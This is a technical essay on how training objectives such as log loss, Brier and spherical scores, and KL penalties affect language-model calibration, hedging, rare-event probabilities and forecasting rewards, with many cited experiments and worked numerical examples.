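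Weighted ensemble sampling has a clearer advantage when evaluators change their definition of harm, because they can reuse the old samples. On another prompt, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, which raised the reference probability from about 1 in 23,000 to 1 in 3,500. The versions that used activations were off by less than 3%, while the two methods that relied on proposals gave estimates about 60% too low, because their proposals favored outputs that met the original definition and rarely produced the milder cases that the new threshold included.

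### From a test set to deployment

After finding a probability for each test query, developers still need to forecast the highest probability among the far larger number of queries they will receive. Jones and colleagues extrapolate from the ten highest probabilities in the test set, using a pattern in which $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the highest probability, shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. If the highest probability is $10^{-8}$ among 100 queries and $10^{-6}$ among 1,000, that factor is 0.75. The forecast is then about 1 in 32,000 for 10,000 queries and 1 in 2,400 for 100,000.

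Researchers used sets of 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000 queries, and 86% of the forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. In their tests of the riskiest query, the forecast was too low 34% of the time.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, explain that the method's forecasts tend to be too high, which is the safer direction, but can be too low when the test set lacks a rare type of high-risk query. If 1 query in 30,000 is of that type, there is a 97% chance that 900 test queries include none and a 95% chance that 90,000 real queries include at least one. Schwarzer and Niekum fine-tuned small models to make their worst failures easier to forecast, which reduced the forecast errors in two experiments. But that training used sets of queries that included the rare type, and evaluators may not have any examples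 of it.

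## How does fine-tuning change the hedging learned in pretraining?

Most people use only fine-tuned models, whose probabilities can differ greatly from those of the base model. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which normally still uses log loss and trains the model to predict example responses. Reinforcement learning often follows, replacing log loss with a reward for the model's own responses.

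### Log loss on example responses

Log loss pushes a realized token's logit up by $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's probability, so SFT pushes hardest on the tokens the model finds least probable. In pretraining, the model often learns the most from those tokens. But by the time of fine-tuning, the model already knows a lot, and an improbable token may reflect only one writer's odd choice of words.

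Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, tested a family of losses that vary how much such tokens count:

$$f_\alpha(p)=\frac{1-p^\alpha}{\alpha}$$

The push on the realized token's logit is now $p^\alpha(1-p)$. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, the loss becomes log loss. At $\alpha=1$, it is the linear loss $1-p$, the improper score from the 60/40 example. Under linear loss, a token with 1% probability gets a push of only 0.0099, a hundredth of what log loss gives it.

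They compared the two losses on maths, on medical questions, and on puzzles that use words drawn in large letters made of keyboard characters. Some of the results for accuracy were:

| Task and model | Average probability of example tokens before SFT | Log loss | Linear loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.81 | 22.7% | 36.5% |
| Maths, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.76 | 6.5% | 10.6% |
| Medicine, Llama-3.1-8B | about 0.5 | 47.2% | 45.9% |
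| Puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B | about 0.01 | 35.2% | 0% |

Which loss works better depends on how much the model has already learned about the task. Where it has learned a lot, the improbable tokens in the examples seem to be mostly noise. A smaller maths model scored 17.0% with ordinary log loss but 32.0% when Li and colleagues left out every token to which it gave a probability below 20%. On the puzzles, however, the right tokens start with a probability of about 1%, and the linear loss hardly changes it. Model size had a similar effect in general instruction tuning, where log loss worked better for a 3-billion-parameter model and the linear loss for a 14-billion-parameter one.

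The linear loss favors forecasts that understate the probability of rare events, an error that accuracy doesn't measure. If the true probabilities are $r_i$ and $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1, the forecast with the lowest expected loss is proportional to $r_i^{1/(1-\alpha)}$. At $\alpha=1/2$ this squares the odds, so an event with a true probability of 1 in 10,000 gets about 1 in 100 million. At $\alpha=1$ the best forecast puts all the probability on the most likely token. Training usually stops well short of that point, but it still moves the model away from distributional hedging.

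Longer examples can reverse the result even in maths. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, fine-tuned four models on worked solutions that averaged 426, 1,337 or 9,062 tokens. The linear loss did better than log loss on the shortest solutions and much worse on the longest. The long solutions are full of words like "wait", "maybe" and "alternatively", where the reasoning changes course. These changes are hard to predict, so the linear loss barely trains the model on them. Two of the models trained with it on the longest solutions averaged more than 20,000 tokens per answer, compared with about 13,000 and 14,000 with log loss, perhaps because they never properly learned when to stop. Yu and colleagues used the same training settings for both losses, though, and the linear loss might do better with settings chosen for it.

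*A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) derives the target distribution that each loss moves the model towards at a given position. Log loss puts 100% of the target on the token in the example. The linear loss puts weight $p$ on that token and $1-p$ on the model's current distribution, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the token. If the model gave the token 10%, its target is only 19%. The linear loss therefore trains as weakly on a fact that is new to the model as on an odd choice of words. Xie and colleagues replace the model's current distribution in this mixture with a blend of that distribution and a teacher model's. This did better than the alternatives in all ten combinations of model and dataset they tested.

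A model trained with log loss learns the true frequencies only by averaging over many similar contexts, and a small fine-tuning set with one response per prompt gives it fewer similar examples to average over.

### Why reinforcement learning concentrates probability

A model's expected reward is the sum of each response's reward times its probability. Moving probability to a response with a higher reward always raises this sum, so the sum is highest when the best response has all the probability. If one response has a reward of 1 and another has a reward of 0.9, the second ends up with a probability of zero.

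Probability can also concentrate among equally good responses. Treat each whole response as a single choice with its own logit. The push on response $i$ is then

$$p_i(R_i-\bar R)$$

where $R_i$ is its reward and $\bar R$ is the average. Suppose a correct response earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, and the model gives 40% to one correct response, 10% to another and the remaining 50% to wrong ones. The average reward is 0.5, so the pushes on the two correct responses are 0.2 and 0.05. The likelier one pulls ahead even though they earn the same. A correct response that starts at one in a million gets a push of 0.0000005.

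*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes dividing each reward by the response's probability, which cancels the factor $p_i$. The best probabilities are then proportional to the rewards.

The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the new distribution $\pi$ and the starting one $\pi_0$, averaged over $\pi$. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the distribution that does best under this penalty:

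$$\pi(y)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

Every response that the starting model could produce keeps a nonzero probability, but that probability can become very small. If the responses with rewards of 1 and 0.9 each start at 50%, they end at 73% and 27% with $\beta=0.1$. With $\beta=0.01$, the second ends at about 1 in 22,000. Responses with equal rewards keep their original ratio, so the 40% and 10% in the earlier example would stay at four to one if training reached this optimum.

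The penalty thus preserves some of the spread from pretraining, including its gaps. If a good response starts with a probability of one in a billion, the formula multiplies that probability by the same factor it applies to any other response with the same reward. *SAGE* (2026) describes the result in practice as stable training with limited exploration, in which likely responses overshadow rare ones.

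### The two directions of KL divergence

The KL penalty in reinforcement learning averages over the fine-tuned model's own responses, whereas log loss averages over the data. The penalty is therefore the reverse of the KL divergence that pretraining minimises, and minimising one can produce a very different model from minimising the other.

Suppose people can walk round a lake to the left or to the right, and 1% of them go straight on and swim. Two models give directions, and neither matches what people do:

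| | Left | Straight on | Right | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 49.5% | 1% | 49.5% | 0 | 0 |
| Model A | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.59 | 0.63 |
| Model B | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.36 | 0.91 |

Forward KL, which training on log loss minimizes, is much lower for model B, even though a third of its suggestions lead into the water. Model A's forward KL is high because it almost never suggests a route that half of walkers take. Model A has the lower reverse KL because it seldom suggests a bad route, even though it has dropped one of the two good ones. Researchers call forward KL mode-covering and reverse KL mode-seeking, where a mode is a peak of the distribution. A model that copied the walkers exactly would score zero on both, so the difference matters only for imperfect models.

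*TMPO* (2026) traces the contrast to possible responses that a model gives zero probability, which make forward KL infinite but have no term in reverse KL. If a model drops a response that used to have a probability of 1% and spreads that 1% proportionally over the others, reverse KL rises by about 0.01 nats. If the response had a probability of one in a million, reverse KL rises by about a millionth of a nat. So the usual reverse KL penalty does little to stop a model from dropping rare responses.

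Developers have a practical reason to use reverse KL. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) points out that computing forward KL towards an ideal distribution requires samples from that distribution. In reinforcement learning, developers have samples only from the current model. However, they can also sample from the starting model, so a forward penalty towards it is feasible.

A forward penalty doesn't stop the concentration either. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that the best strategy still ends up with nearly all the probability if its reward advantage is large compared with $\beta$. But the forward penalty leaves the other strategies far more probability than the reverse penalty does. Suppose the best strategy starts at 20%, every other strategy's reward is 0.5 lower, and $\beta$ is 0.01. The others' total probability is then about 1.6% under the forward penalty and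 less than $10^{-21}$ under the reverse penalty.

Keeping more of the hedging learned in pretraining isn't always an advantage. In a maths experiment with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) got better results with a reverse KL penalty than with a forward one, probably because the forward penalty kept the model more random than maths requires.

### Calibration before and after fine-tuning

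The best-known early evidence of how fine-tuning affects calibration is in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. Its charts for multiple-choice questions, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show that the pretrained model was well calibrated and that calibration was noticeably worse after reinforcement learning.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* extended the comparison to open questions, in more than 650 tests of models with up to 72 billion parameters. The researchers drew 50 responses per question, grouped them by meaning and took the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence. Base models that answered directly were well calibrated, even the small ones, but many fine-tuned models were overconfident. In one model family, the base model and a version with only SFT were better calibrated than a version also trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs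 of responses where a rater preferred one to the other.

They explain this by arguing that pretraining shouldn't miss easy ways to reduce the loss. If a model is 70% confident on questions that it gets right 60% of the time, lowering its confidence to 60% would reduce its loss by about 0.023 nats per question. The model can learn to do this if it can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer. The same mathematics applies to any proper loss, so this kind of calibration doesn't depend on log loss being local or unbounded.

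DPO complicates the contrast between log loss and what comes after it, because DPO uses log loss too. It applies log loss to the yes-or-no question of which response the rater preferred:

$$-\ln\sigma(\beta\Delta),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $\Delta$ is how much training has raised the log probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. If each pair has a single verdict, the loss keeps falling as $\Delta$ grows, because the best forecast of that verdict is certainty. Log loss can therefore remove distributional hedging when it scores preferences instead of text.

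*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the overall change on 22,267 factual questions. It defines a model's confidence as the geometric mean of the probabilities of its answer's tokens. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, and a confident error is a wrong answer given with at least 95% confidence.

| Model | Calibration error, base | After fine-tuning | Confident errors, base | After fine-tuning |
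|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.097 | 0.378 | 97 | 1,366 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.042 | 0.400 | 50 | 1,768 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.018 | 0.262 | 38 | 596 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.017 | 0.264 | 56 | 560 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.066 | 0.371 | 104 | 2,061 |

The fine-tuned models were also confidently right more often, so part of the increase in confident errors comes from higher confidence overall. But fine-tuning also raised the share of confident answers that were wrong, from about 3% to 26% in Qwen3-8B.

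Some of this effect comes from the chat format. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) notes that earlier studies had tested instruction-tuned models only in that format, so the format's contribution was unknown. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites evidence that instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer when it is presented as their own than when a user supplies it.

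Huang and colleagues tested the effect of the chat format by giving three fine-tuned models the same plain prompts as the base models. Confident errors stayed well above the base level, but without the chat format the increase shrank by about half in Mistral-7B, two-thirds in Qwen3-8B and 85% in Llama-3-8B. These figures don't really support the paper's conclusion that changes to the weights explain most of the increase. The exact proportions are uncertain because the counts for Qwen3-8B differ a lot between the paper's two experiments.

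Further training with log loss can undo some of the damage that reinforcement learning does to calibration. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to restore calibration in a Qwen3 model that had already been through reinforcement learning. More reinforcement learning on the same data raised accuracy, which narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy without fixing the underlying problem. The training data covered the same benchmarks as the tests, so the improvement from SFT may not carry over to other questions.

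A model's confidence can still be useful after reinforcement learning. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, trained copies of one model in different ways and tested them on maths. Before the reinforcement learning version began to reason, its confidence was worse than chance at separating problems it would solve from ones it wouldn't, but after it had finished, its confidence was informative. A majority vote among all its answers was right 57.4% of the time, compared with 62.8% for a vote among the most confident tenth. For the version trained by supervised fine-tuning, which uses log loss, the same filter lowered accuracy from 59.8% to 54.4%, so training with log loss doesn't guarantee that a model's most confident answers will be its most accurate.

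### Why models guess

The birthday theorem implies that a well-calibrated base model must make some errors. Kalai and colleagues also explain why log loss should produce the calibration that this result requires. If a model assigns too much or too little total probability to the statements above some probability threshold, multiplying all of their probabilities by a suitable common factor would lower the log loss. Training should therefore make that correction.

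*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) made an earlier version of the argument. Kalai and colleagues agree that a model could just say "I don't know", and say that errors are inevitable only for base models. A program with a database, a calculator and "I don't know" for everything else would never make a factual error. It would be badly calibrated in their sense, because its output wouldn't resemble the training text. But a system can have the right level of doubt about a fact and still decline to answer, for example by giving every date a 1 in 365 chance and not naming one.

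Another objection is that the theorem assumes error-free training data and test prompts that resemble it. Kalai and colleagues answer that real data would lead to more errors, so the theorem gives a minimum error rate. This answer is reasonable for a base model, but the minimum doesn't predict how often a fine-tuned model with a search engine will be wrong.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that fine-tuned models still guess because of how they are graded. If a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, a guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average, while abstaining earns nothing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks examined in the paper gave no credit for abstaining. The paper suggests telling the model to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, and that a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. With $t$ at 0.9, the penalty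 is 9 points, and guessing raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 90%.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* tested the incentive on 4,326 factual questions. Four leading models from late 2025 answered each question twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. For Gemini 3 Pro, this check cut wrong answers from 28% to 9% but also lowered accuracy from 71% to 61%, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it. When the prompt stated penalties for wrong answers, the check improved every model's score. Without the check, all four models scored below zero when a wrong answer lost 3 or 9 points, which is worse than they would have scored by never answering.

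Benchmarks aren't training rewards, and the experiment doesn't measure how much guessing benchmarks cause. The paper argues that benchmark scores still shape models indirectly, because developers use them to choose data and methods. It also acknowledges that ordinary users rarely state a confidence threshold, so the usual tests, which don't state one either, are closer to real use.

### Does log loss make chat models hedge?

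Chat models are well known for caveats. Log loss, which penalizes confident mistakes without limit, could explain these caveats only if the spread of probability learned in pretraining survived fine-tuning and then appeared as cautious words or numbers.

There is little evidence for either step. On factual questions, fine-tuning mostly makes models more confident. Cao and colleagues found that instruction tuning lowered the entropy of generated text, and lowered it too much in the largest models. In Eikema and colleagues' experiment, how sure a model sounded was almost unrelated to how much its sampled answers agreed. If caveats came from the spread, they should be more common on questions where the samples disagree.

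Models also tend to report too much confidence. In *BAS* (2026), five models typically had calibration errors of 60 to 90 percentage points on hard factual questions, nearly all of it overconfidence. A correction fitted to a separate set of questions reduced the error to single digits.

The best evidence of underconfidence comes from models that reason before answering. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, base models that wrote out their reasoning on school maths problems were underconfident, because the most common answer was nearly always right but made up only a weak plurality of the samples. The researchers had predicted poor calibration, since a model can't predict its answer before working it out. The fine-tuned models were underconfident on the same problems but overconfident on harder maths.

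This might contribute to underconfident forecasts, such as o3's 97% for the swimming record, but nobody has shown that it does. Alur and colleagues suspected fine-tuning instead. The evidence that forecasts drift towards 50% at all is mixed, and overconfidence about trivia doesn't settle whether they do, because a model could be too sure of facts and too unsure about the future.

Rater preferences and safety training could also change how much a model hedges, independently of how it spreads probability. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so training on their preferences should remove caveats. Safety training could add them back. If developers reward a model for recommending a doctor whenever someone mentions a symptom, it will do so even when it is sure of the diagnosis. This is plausible, but none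 of the calibration studies above separates the effects of safety training from those of the rest of fine-tuning.

The effect of prompts is easier to demonstrate, because the weights stay the same. When Huang and colleagues told a Llama model to express uncertainty, its confident errors fell by only 5.6%, and it kept just 65% of its correct answers. In *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), an instruction to abstain when evidence was missing stopped GPT-4o from making up answers in a 50-question test, but the model also abstained on 10% of the questions it could have answered. A company that puts such an instruction in its hidden prompt can make a model sound timid without retraining it.

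Models may also copy hedges from example responses. The long maths solutions that Yu and colleagues used contain "maybe" in many places, and log loss teaches a model to write it there. Models trained only on solutions with wrong answers did 97.7% as well on maths as models trained on correct solutions, which suggests that this kind of supervised fine-tuning mostly teaches a way of working. A model could learn to write "maybe" in the same way, regardless of how uncertain it is.

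To isolate the effect of log loss, researchers would have to pretrain otherwise identical models with log loss and with another strictly proper score, fine-tune them in the same way, and compare how often they hedge on questions they answer equally well. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment.

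## How do Brier and spherical scores compare with log loss as training objectives?

Researchers have trained translation and summarisation models from scratch with the Brier and spherical scores, fine-tuned larger models with them, and used them as rewards in reinforcement learning. These experiments are smaller than the pretraining of a modern chat model. The scores also differ in several ways at once, so it takes some care to work out which difference caused a result.

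### The formulas

Let $q_v$ be the probability the model gives to outcome $v$, and let $y$ be the outcome that occurs. As losses, the scores are:

$$\text{Brier}=1-2q_y+\sum_v q_v^2$$

$$\text{Spherical}=-\frac{q_y}{\sqrt{\sum_v q_v^2}}$$

$$\alpha\text{-power}=\frac{1-\alpha q_y^{\alpha-1}}{\alpha-1}+\sum_v q_v^{\alpha},\qquad \alpha>1$$

The α-power score is the Brier score at $\alpha=2$. *Calibeating for general proper losses* (2026) points out that, with the scaling used here, the α-power score converges to log loss as $\alpha$ approaches 1.

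Outcomes that didn't occur enter only through the sums over $v$. To see how much they matter, take a model that gave "Thursday" 30% when "Thursday" was the next word. The rest of its probability could all be on "Wednesday", or it could be split evenly among seven words:

| Score | Other 70% on one word | Other 70% on seven words |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| α-power, α = 1.1 | 1.19 | 1.07 |
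| α-power, α = 1.5 | 1.11 | 0.74 |
| Brier (α = 2) | 0.98 | 0.56 |
| Spherical | −0.39 | −0.75 |

All the non-local scores penalise the model more for concentrating probability on a single wrong word than for spreading it over several. As $\alpha$ falls towards 1, this difference shrinks, but the largest possible α-power loss, $\alpha/(\alpha-1)$, grows from 2 for the Brier score to 11 at $\alpha=1.1$ and 101 at $\alpha=1.01$. The score therefore becomes local and unbounded together, so an experiment that only varies $\alpha$ can't show which property matters.

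### Training translation models

To their knowledge, Shao, Meng and colleagues were the first to try training language generators with scoring rules other than log loss, in *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024). Computing the Brier score of a whole sentence is impractical, so they scored each token and added up the scores. The total is still strictly proper, because it is lowest only when the model's distribution is right at every position.

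When models were trained from scratch on English–German translation, English–French translation and news summarisation, log loss converged fastest and ended with the best results on all three tasks. The spherical score came second and the Brier score last.

Shao and colleagues suggest two reasons: log loss has larger gradients early in training, and their training settings came from earlier work that used log loss. The first can be checked with a calculation. An untrained model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, about the size they used, gives each token a probability of roughly 1 in 32,000. The upward push on the correct token's logit is then almost 1 under log loss. Under the spherical score it is $S(1-S^2)$, or about 0.0056, where $S$ is the correct token's probability $q_y$ divided by the square root of the sum of all the squared token probabilities. Under the Brier score it is about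 0.00006. These sizes match the order in which the models converged, although optimisers such as Adam rescale gradients and would remove some of the disadvantage.

Bounded losses push only weakly on improbable tokens. If the push stayed strong however far the correct token's logit fell, the loss would grow without limit. The Brier score also pushes weakly on improbable answers to yes-or-no questions. Boundedness is therefore enough to explain the slow start, without appealing to non-locality.

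The results were different when a model had already trained with log loss. Shao and colleagues switched the loss for the last part of training, keeping the total number of steps the same. They also fine-tuned two LLaMA models, which Meta had pretrained with log loss, on 52,000 examples of instructions and responses. The table gives translation quality in BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation (higher is better). The LLaMA figures are averages over four translation directions.

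| Model | Log loss | Brier | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 27.6 | 28.0 | 28.1 |
| English–French | 41.9 | 42.5 | 42.1 |
| LLaMA-7B | 17.6 | 20.9 | 21.0 |
| LLaMA-13B | 20.7 | 22.4 | 22.1 |

Except on open-ended questions, the Brier and spherical scores did better than log loss in every comparison, and much better for LLaMA-7B. On open-ended questions, LLaMA models fine-tuned with the Brier or spherical score were better at extracting information and reasoning, while those fine-tuned with log loss were better at writing and role-play.

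BLEU barely measures performance on the tail, though. The researchers generated translations with beam search, which looks for a highly probable sentence, so a model could get an excellent BLEU score with badly wrong probabilities for rare words. This may have happened when they fine-tuned the English–German model with the Brier or spherical score. The BLEU, Brier and spherical scores all improved, but the log score on the test set got significantly worse, probably because the model was giving some words in the human translations much less probability than before.

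### Putting the steep penalty back

Developers of translation models often use label smoothing, which trains a model to keep a little probability on every token. With a smoothing factor of $\varepsilon$ and $m$ tokens, each token's target probability is at least $\varepsilon/m$. For example, if there are 100 tokens and the factor is 0.1, the target is 90.1% for the observed token and 0.1% for each of the others.

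A model that puts 100% on the right word despite the smoothing has an infinite expected log loss. Its expected Brier loss is 0.0099 above the minimum, and its expected spherical loss is less than 0.0001 above its minimum. Bounded scores like these barely penalize a model for dropping the small probabilities that the smoothing gives to other words.

Shao and colleagues dealt with this by adding a logarithmic penalty for tokens below the target:

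$$-\frac{\varepsilon}{m}\sum_{v:\,q_v<\varepsilon/m}\ln q_v$$

They tested it on translation from ten languages into English, starting from a model trained with log loss and label smoothing. That model had an average BLEU score of 33.91.

| Fine-tuning | Brier | Spherical |
|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 33.63 | 33.86 |
| Smoothing | 33.80 | 33.89 |
| Smoothing and logarithmic penalty | 34.49 | 34.43 |

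Without the extra penalty, neither score beat the original model. The improvement in the last row came from restoring an unbounded penalty for very small probabilities, not from a change in locality, since both scores were non-local in every row. The experiment shows that a bounded score gives too little weight to small probabilities, but not that the added penalty makes them accurate, because label smoothing gives absurd tokens the same minimum probability as sensible ones.

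### Later uses of the Brier score

The sum of squares in the Brier score is the chance that two independent samples from the model are identical. Developers can therefore estimate the score from samples alone, by checking how often they match the real text and each other. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) uses this for models that generate text without computing token probabilities. To validate the measure, the paper tests it on ordinary language models during training and reports a correlation of −0.966 with log loss, which is negative because higher is better in the paper's version of the Brier score. The two scores could still disagree greatly about rare tokens, because these barely affect the average of either score.

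Other developers have trained with squared scores. *Continued Training of Continuous Language Flows with Token Identity Squared Supervision* (2026) applies one to models that generate text through continuous vectors. *this-that-model-1.0* (2026) describes a model that chooses between options and was trained on a weighted average of log loss and the Brier score. Its developers like the Brier score because "it does not pay unboundedly for rare confident errors". The penalty for such errors is still unbounded in their weighted average, however, because the average includes log loss.

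### Five scores as rewards for forecasting

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) made the most direct comparison of the scores as rewards in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*. They trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to forecast news events 7 to 90 days ahead. A typical question was whether US inflation would reach 4% in a given month's report. For each question, the model read summaries of earlier news, reasoned, and stated a probability. It produced eight such responses per question, and training reinforced those whose forecasts scored better than the average of the eight.

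The researchers used 7,076 questions for training and 965 for testing, of which 28.5% resolved "yes". Only the reward changed between versions. Besides the log, Brier and spherical scores, they tried two members of the beta family. Beta(2,8) puts most weight on low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) on those near 50%. The Brier scores here count only the "yes" outcome.

| Reward | Log loss | Brier score | Calibration error |
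|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.559 | 0.1861 | 0.110 |
| Log | 0.513 | 0.1653 | 0.043 |
| Brier | 0.519 | 0.1648 | 0.057 |
| Spherical | 0.527 | 0.1680 | 0.054 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.522 | 0.1677 | 0.045 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.554 | 0.1731 | 0.095 |

Training with any of the five rewards helped, and the choice among the first four mattered much less than whether the model was trained at all. The model trained on the log score had the best log score, and the model trained on the Brier score had the best Brier score, though only by 0.0005.

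The table comes from a single training run per reward, so that lead could easily be luck. When Turtel and colleagues ran the log and Brier versions three times each, the log runs did better on average even on the Brier score, 0.1651 against 0.1662. Their average calibration error was also lower, 0.043 against 0.066, although the worst log run was less well calibrated than the best Brier run. The clearest difference was in log loss, where all three log-trained models beat all three Brier-trained ones.

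The overall scores may hide differences between the models. The researchers used a statistical model to divide the gains into lower bias, less random noise and better use of information. Log-trained models gained more from lower bias and noise, while Brier-trained models gained more from better use of information, and this pattern held across the three runs. The models also used very different amounts of computation, with the Beta(8,8) version writing about 2,700 tokens per answer on the test, the Brier version about 1,100 and the log version about 450.

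These results could come from the shape of the scores (how heavily they weight different probabilities), from chance, or from the training settings, which the researchers didn't tune for each reward. Locality can't explain them, because every question had two outcomes and every two-outcome score is local.

The study also can't show which reward is better for very rare events. The researchers clipped all probabilities to between 0.001 and 0.999, so the log reward was never worse than about −6.9, and a forecast of 1 in a million got the same reward as a forecast of 1 in 1,000. In effect, they compared the other scores with a bounded version of log loss, which lacks the unlimited penalty that most distinguishes log loss for catastrophes.

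### How a floor can make zero the best forecast

Clipping is a standard way to stop an infinite loss from ruining a training run. In *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained the open model GLM-4.5-Air to search a news archive and forecast the same event on several dates. Their main experiments used the Brier score as the reward. They also tried clipped log loss, where the software scored the outcome that occurred as having a probability of 0.001 if the model had given it less than that.

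They show with a counterexample that this floored score is no longer proper. Suppose an event has a probability of 1 in 2,000, which is below the floor of 1 in 1,000. If the event happens, the loss is $\ln 1000$, or about 6.9, whether the forecast was 1 in 2,000 or zero. If it doesn't happen, the honest forecast has a loss of $-\ln(0.9995)$, or about 0.0005, and a forecast of zero has no loss. Forecasting zero therefore gives a slightly lower expected loss than the honest forecast.

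The table compares this with the two-outcome Brier score and with the clipping Turtel and colleagues used, which changes the forecast before it is scored. All figures are expected losses.

| Forecast | Log loss | Floor on the realized outcome | Clipped forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | 0.00345 | 0.00445 | 0.0010000 |
| 1 in 2,000 (correct) | 0.00430 | 0.00395 | 0.00445 | 0.0009995 |
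| 1 in 1,000 | 0.00445 | 0.00445 | 0.00445 | 0.0010000 |

With the floor, a forecast of zero has the best expected score. With clipped forecasts, all forecasts at or below 1 in 1,000 score the same, so the forecaster has no reason to prefer either zero or the correct probability. Only ordinary log loss and the Brier score give the correct forecast the best expected score, and the Brier score does so by a margin of 0.0000005.

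The floor also distorts some forecasts above 0.001. For an event with probability $p$, a forecast of zero has an expected loss of $p\ln 1000$, while an honest forecast above the floor has an expected loss of about $p\,(1+\ln(1/p))$. Zero therefore has the lower expected loss for any event rarer than about 1 in 370. Lowering the floor to one in a million would move that threshold to about 1 in 370,000.

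The floor causes this flaw, not log loss itself. Bernardo's theorem implies that the floored score can't be strictly proper when there are three or more outcomes, because it is local and bounded. A developer who adds a floor to make log loss safe for training can end up with a reward that trains models to assign zero probability to unlikely disasters.

### When the training method rescales the reward

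Models can also learn to forecast zero under the Brier score. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on Polymarket questions, with the Brier score as the reward. One version was asked whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event. It described the probability as "extremely low, almost zero" and gave a forecast of 0.000. Of this version's forecasts, 39.3% were below 10% or above 90%, many of them exactly 0 or 1.

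The cause seems to be a division step in GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. GRPO takes a group of responses to the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. When the researchers left out the division, the share of extreme forecasts fell to 7.9%. That version had other problems, including gibberish and sudden switches into Chinese.

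Ye and colleagues work out what the division does. For large groups, training aims at a distorted distribution, in which each outcome's true probability is divided by how much the forecasts' scores vary when that outcome occurs. Rare outcomes lose the most. If an event has a 1% chance, and half the model's forecasts are 0.5% and half are 1.5%, their log scores have a standard deviation of 0.55 when the event happens and 0.005 when it doesn't. The distorted target is then about 1 in 11,000. For the Brier score it is about 1 in 10,000. (This ignores a small constant that GRPO adds to avoid dividing by zero.)

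The two scores give such similar results because, under any smooth proper score for a yes-or-no event, the ratio of the two sensitivities at a forecast of $q$ is $(1-q)/q$, regardless of whether the score is bounded or local. In experiments with log and Brier rewards, Ye and colleagues found that the division made forecasts worse by both scores but hardly changed how often the outcome the model rated most likely was right.

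Training without the division improved GLM-4.5-Air's Brier score on 230 events from 0.731 to 0.626, where guessing evenly among the options would have scored 0.771. Most of the gain came from giving better probabilities based on the same articles, and a smaller part came from finding more useful articles.

### Rewarding correct answers and honest confidence together

An unbounded penalty causes a separate problem when a model chooses its own answer and then states how confident it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, give a model 1 point for a correct answer and subtract a score for its stated confidence. They prove that with the Brier score, the best strategy is to give the answer most likely to be right and state its true probability, which may not be the best strategy with log loss.

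The formulas for expected reward show why. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right and the model honestly reports $p$, then with the yes-only Brier score the expected reward is

$$p-p(1-p)=p^2$$

With log loss it is

$$p+p\ln p+(1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

| Chance of being right | Reward with Brier score | Reward with log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.01 | −0.23 |
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.31 |
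| 50% | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 70% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.57 |

Under log loss, a model whose best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right scores higher by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence in it. It gives up the chance of a point for correctness but avoids any penalty for uncertainty.

Giving correctness more weight reduces the problem but doesn't solve it. When an answer with a stated confidence of $p$ is right instead of wrong, the log loss on the confidence is higher by $\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$. This difference has no limit as $p$ approaches zero, so it exceeds any weight the developer chooses if the answer is unlikely enough. At a weight of 5, the expected reward still falls as accuracy rises from 0 to about 0.7%. For the Brier score, the difference is $1-2p$. This is never more than 1, and neither is the difference for the spherical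 score, so a weight of 1 is enough for both.

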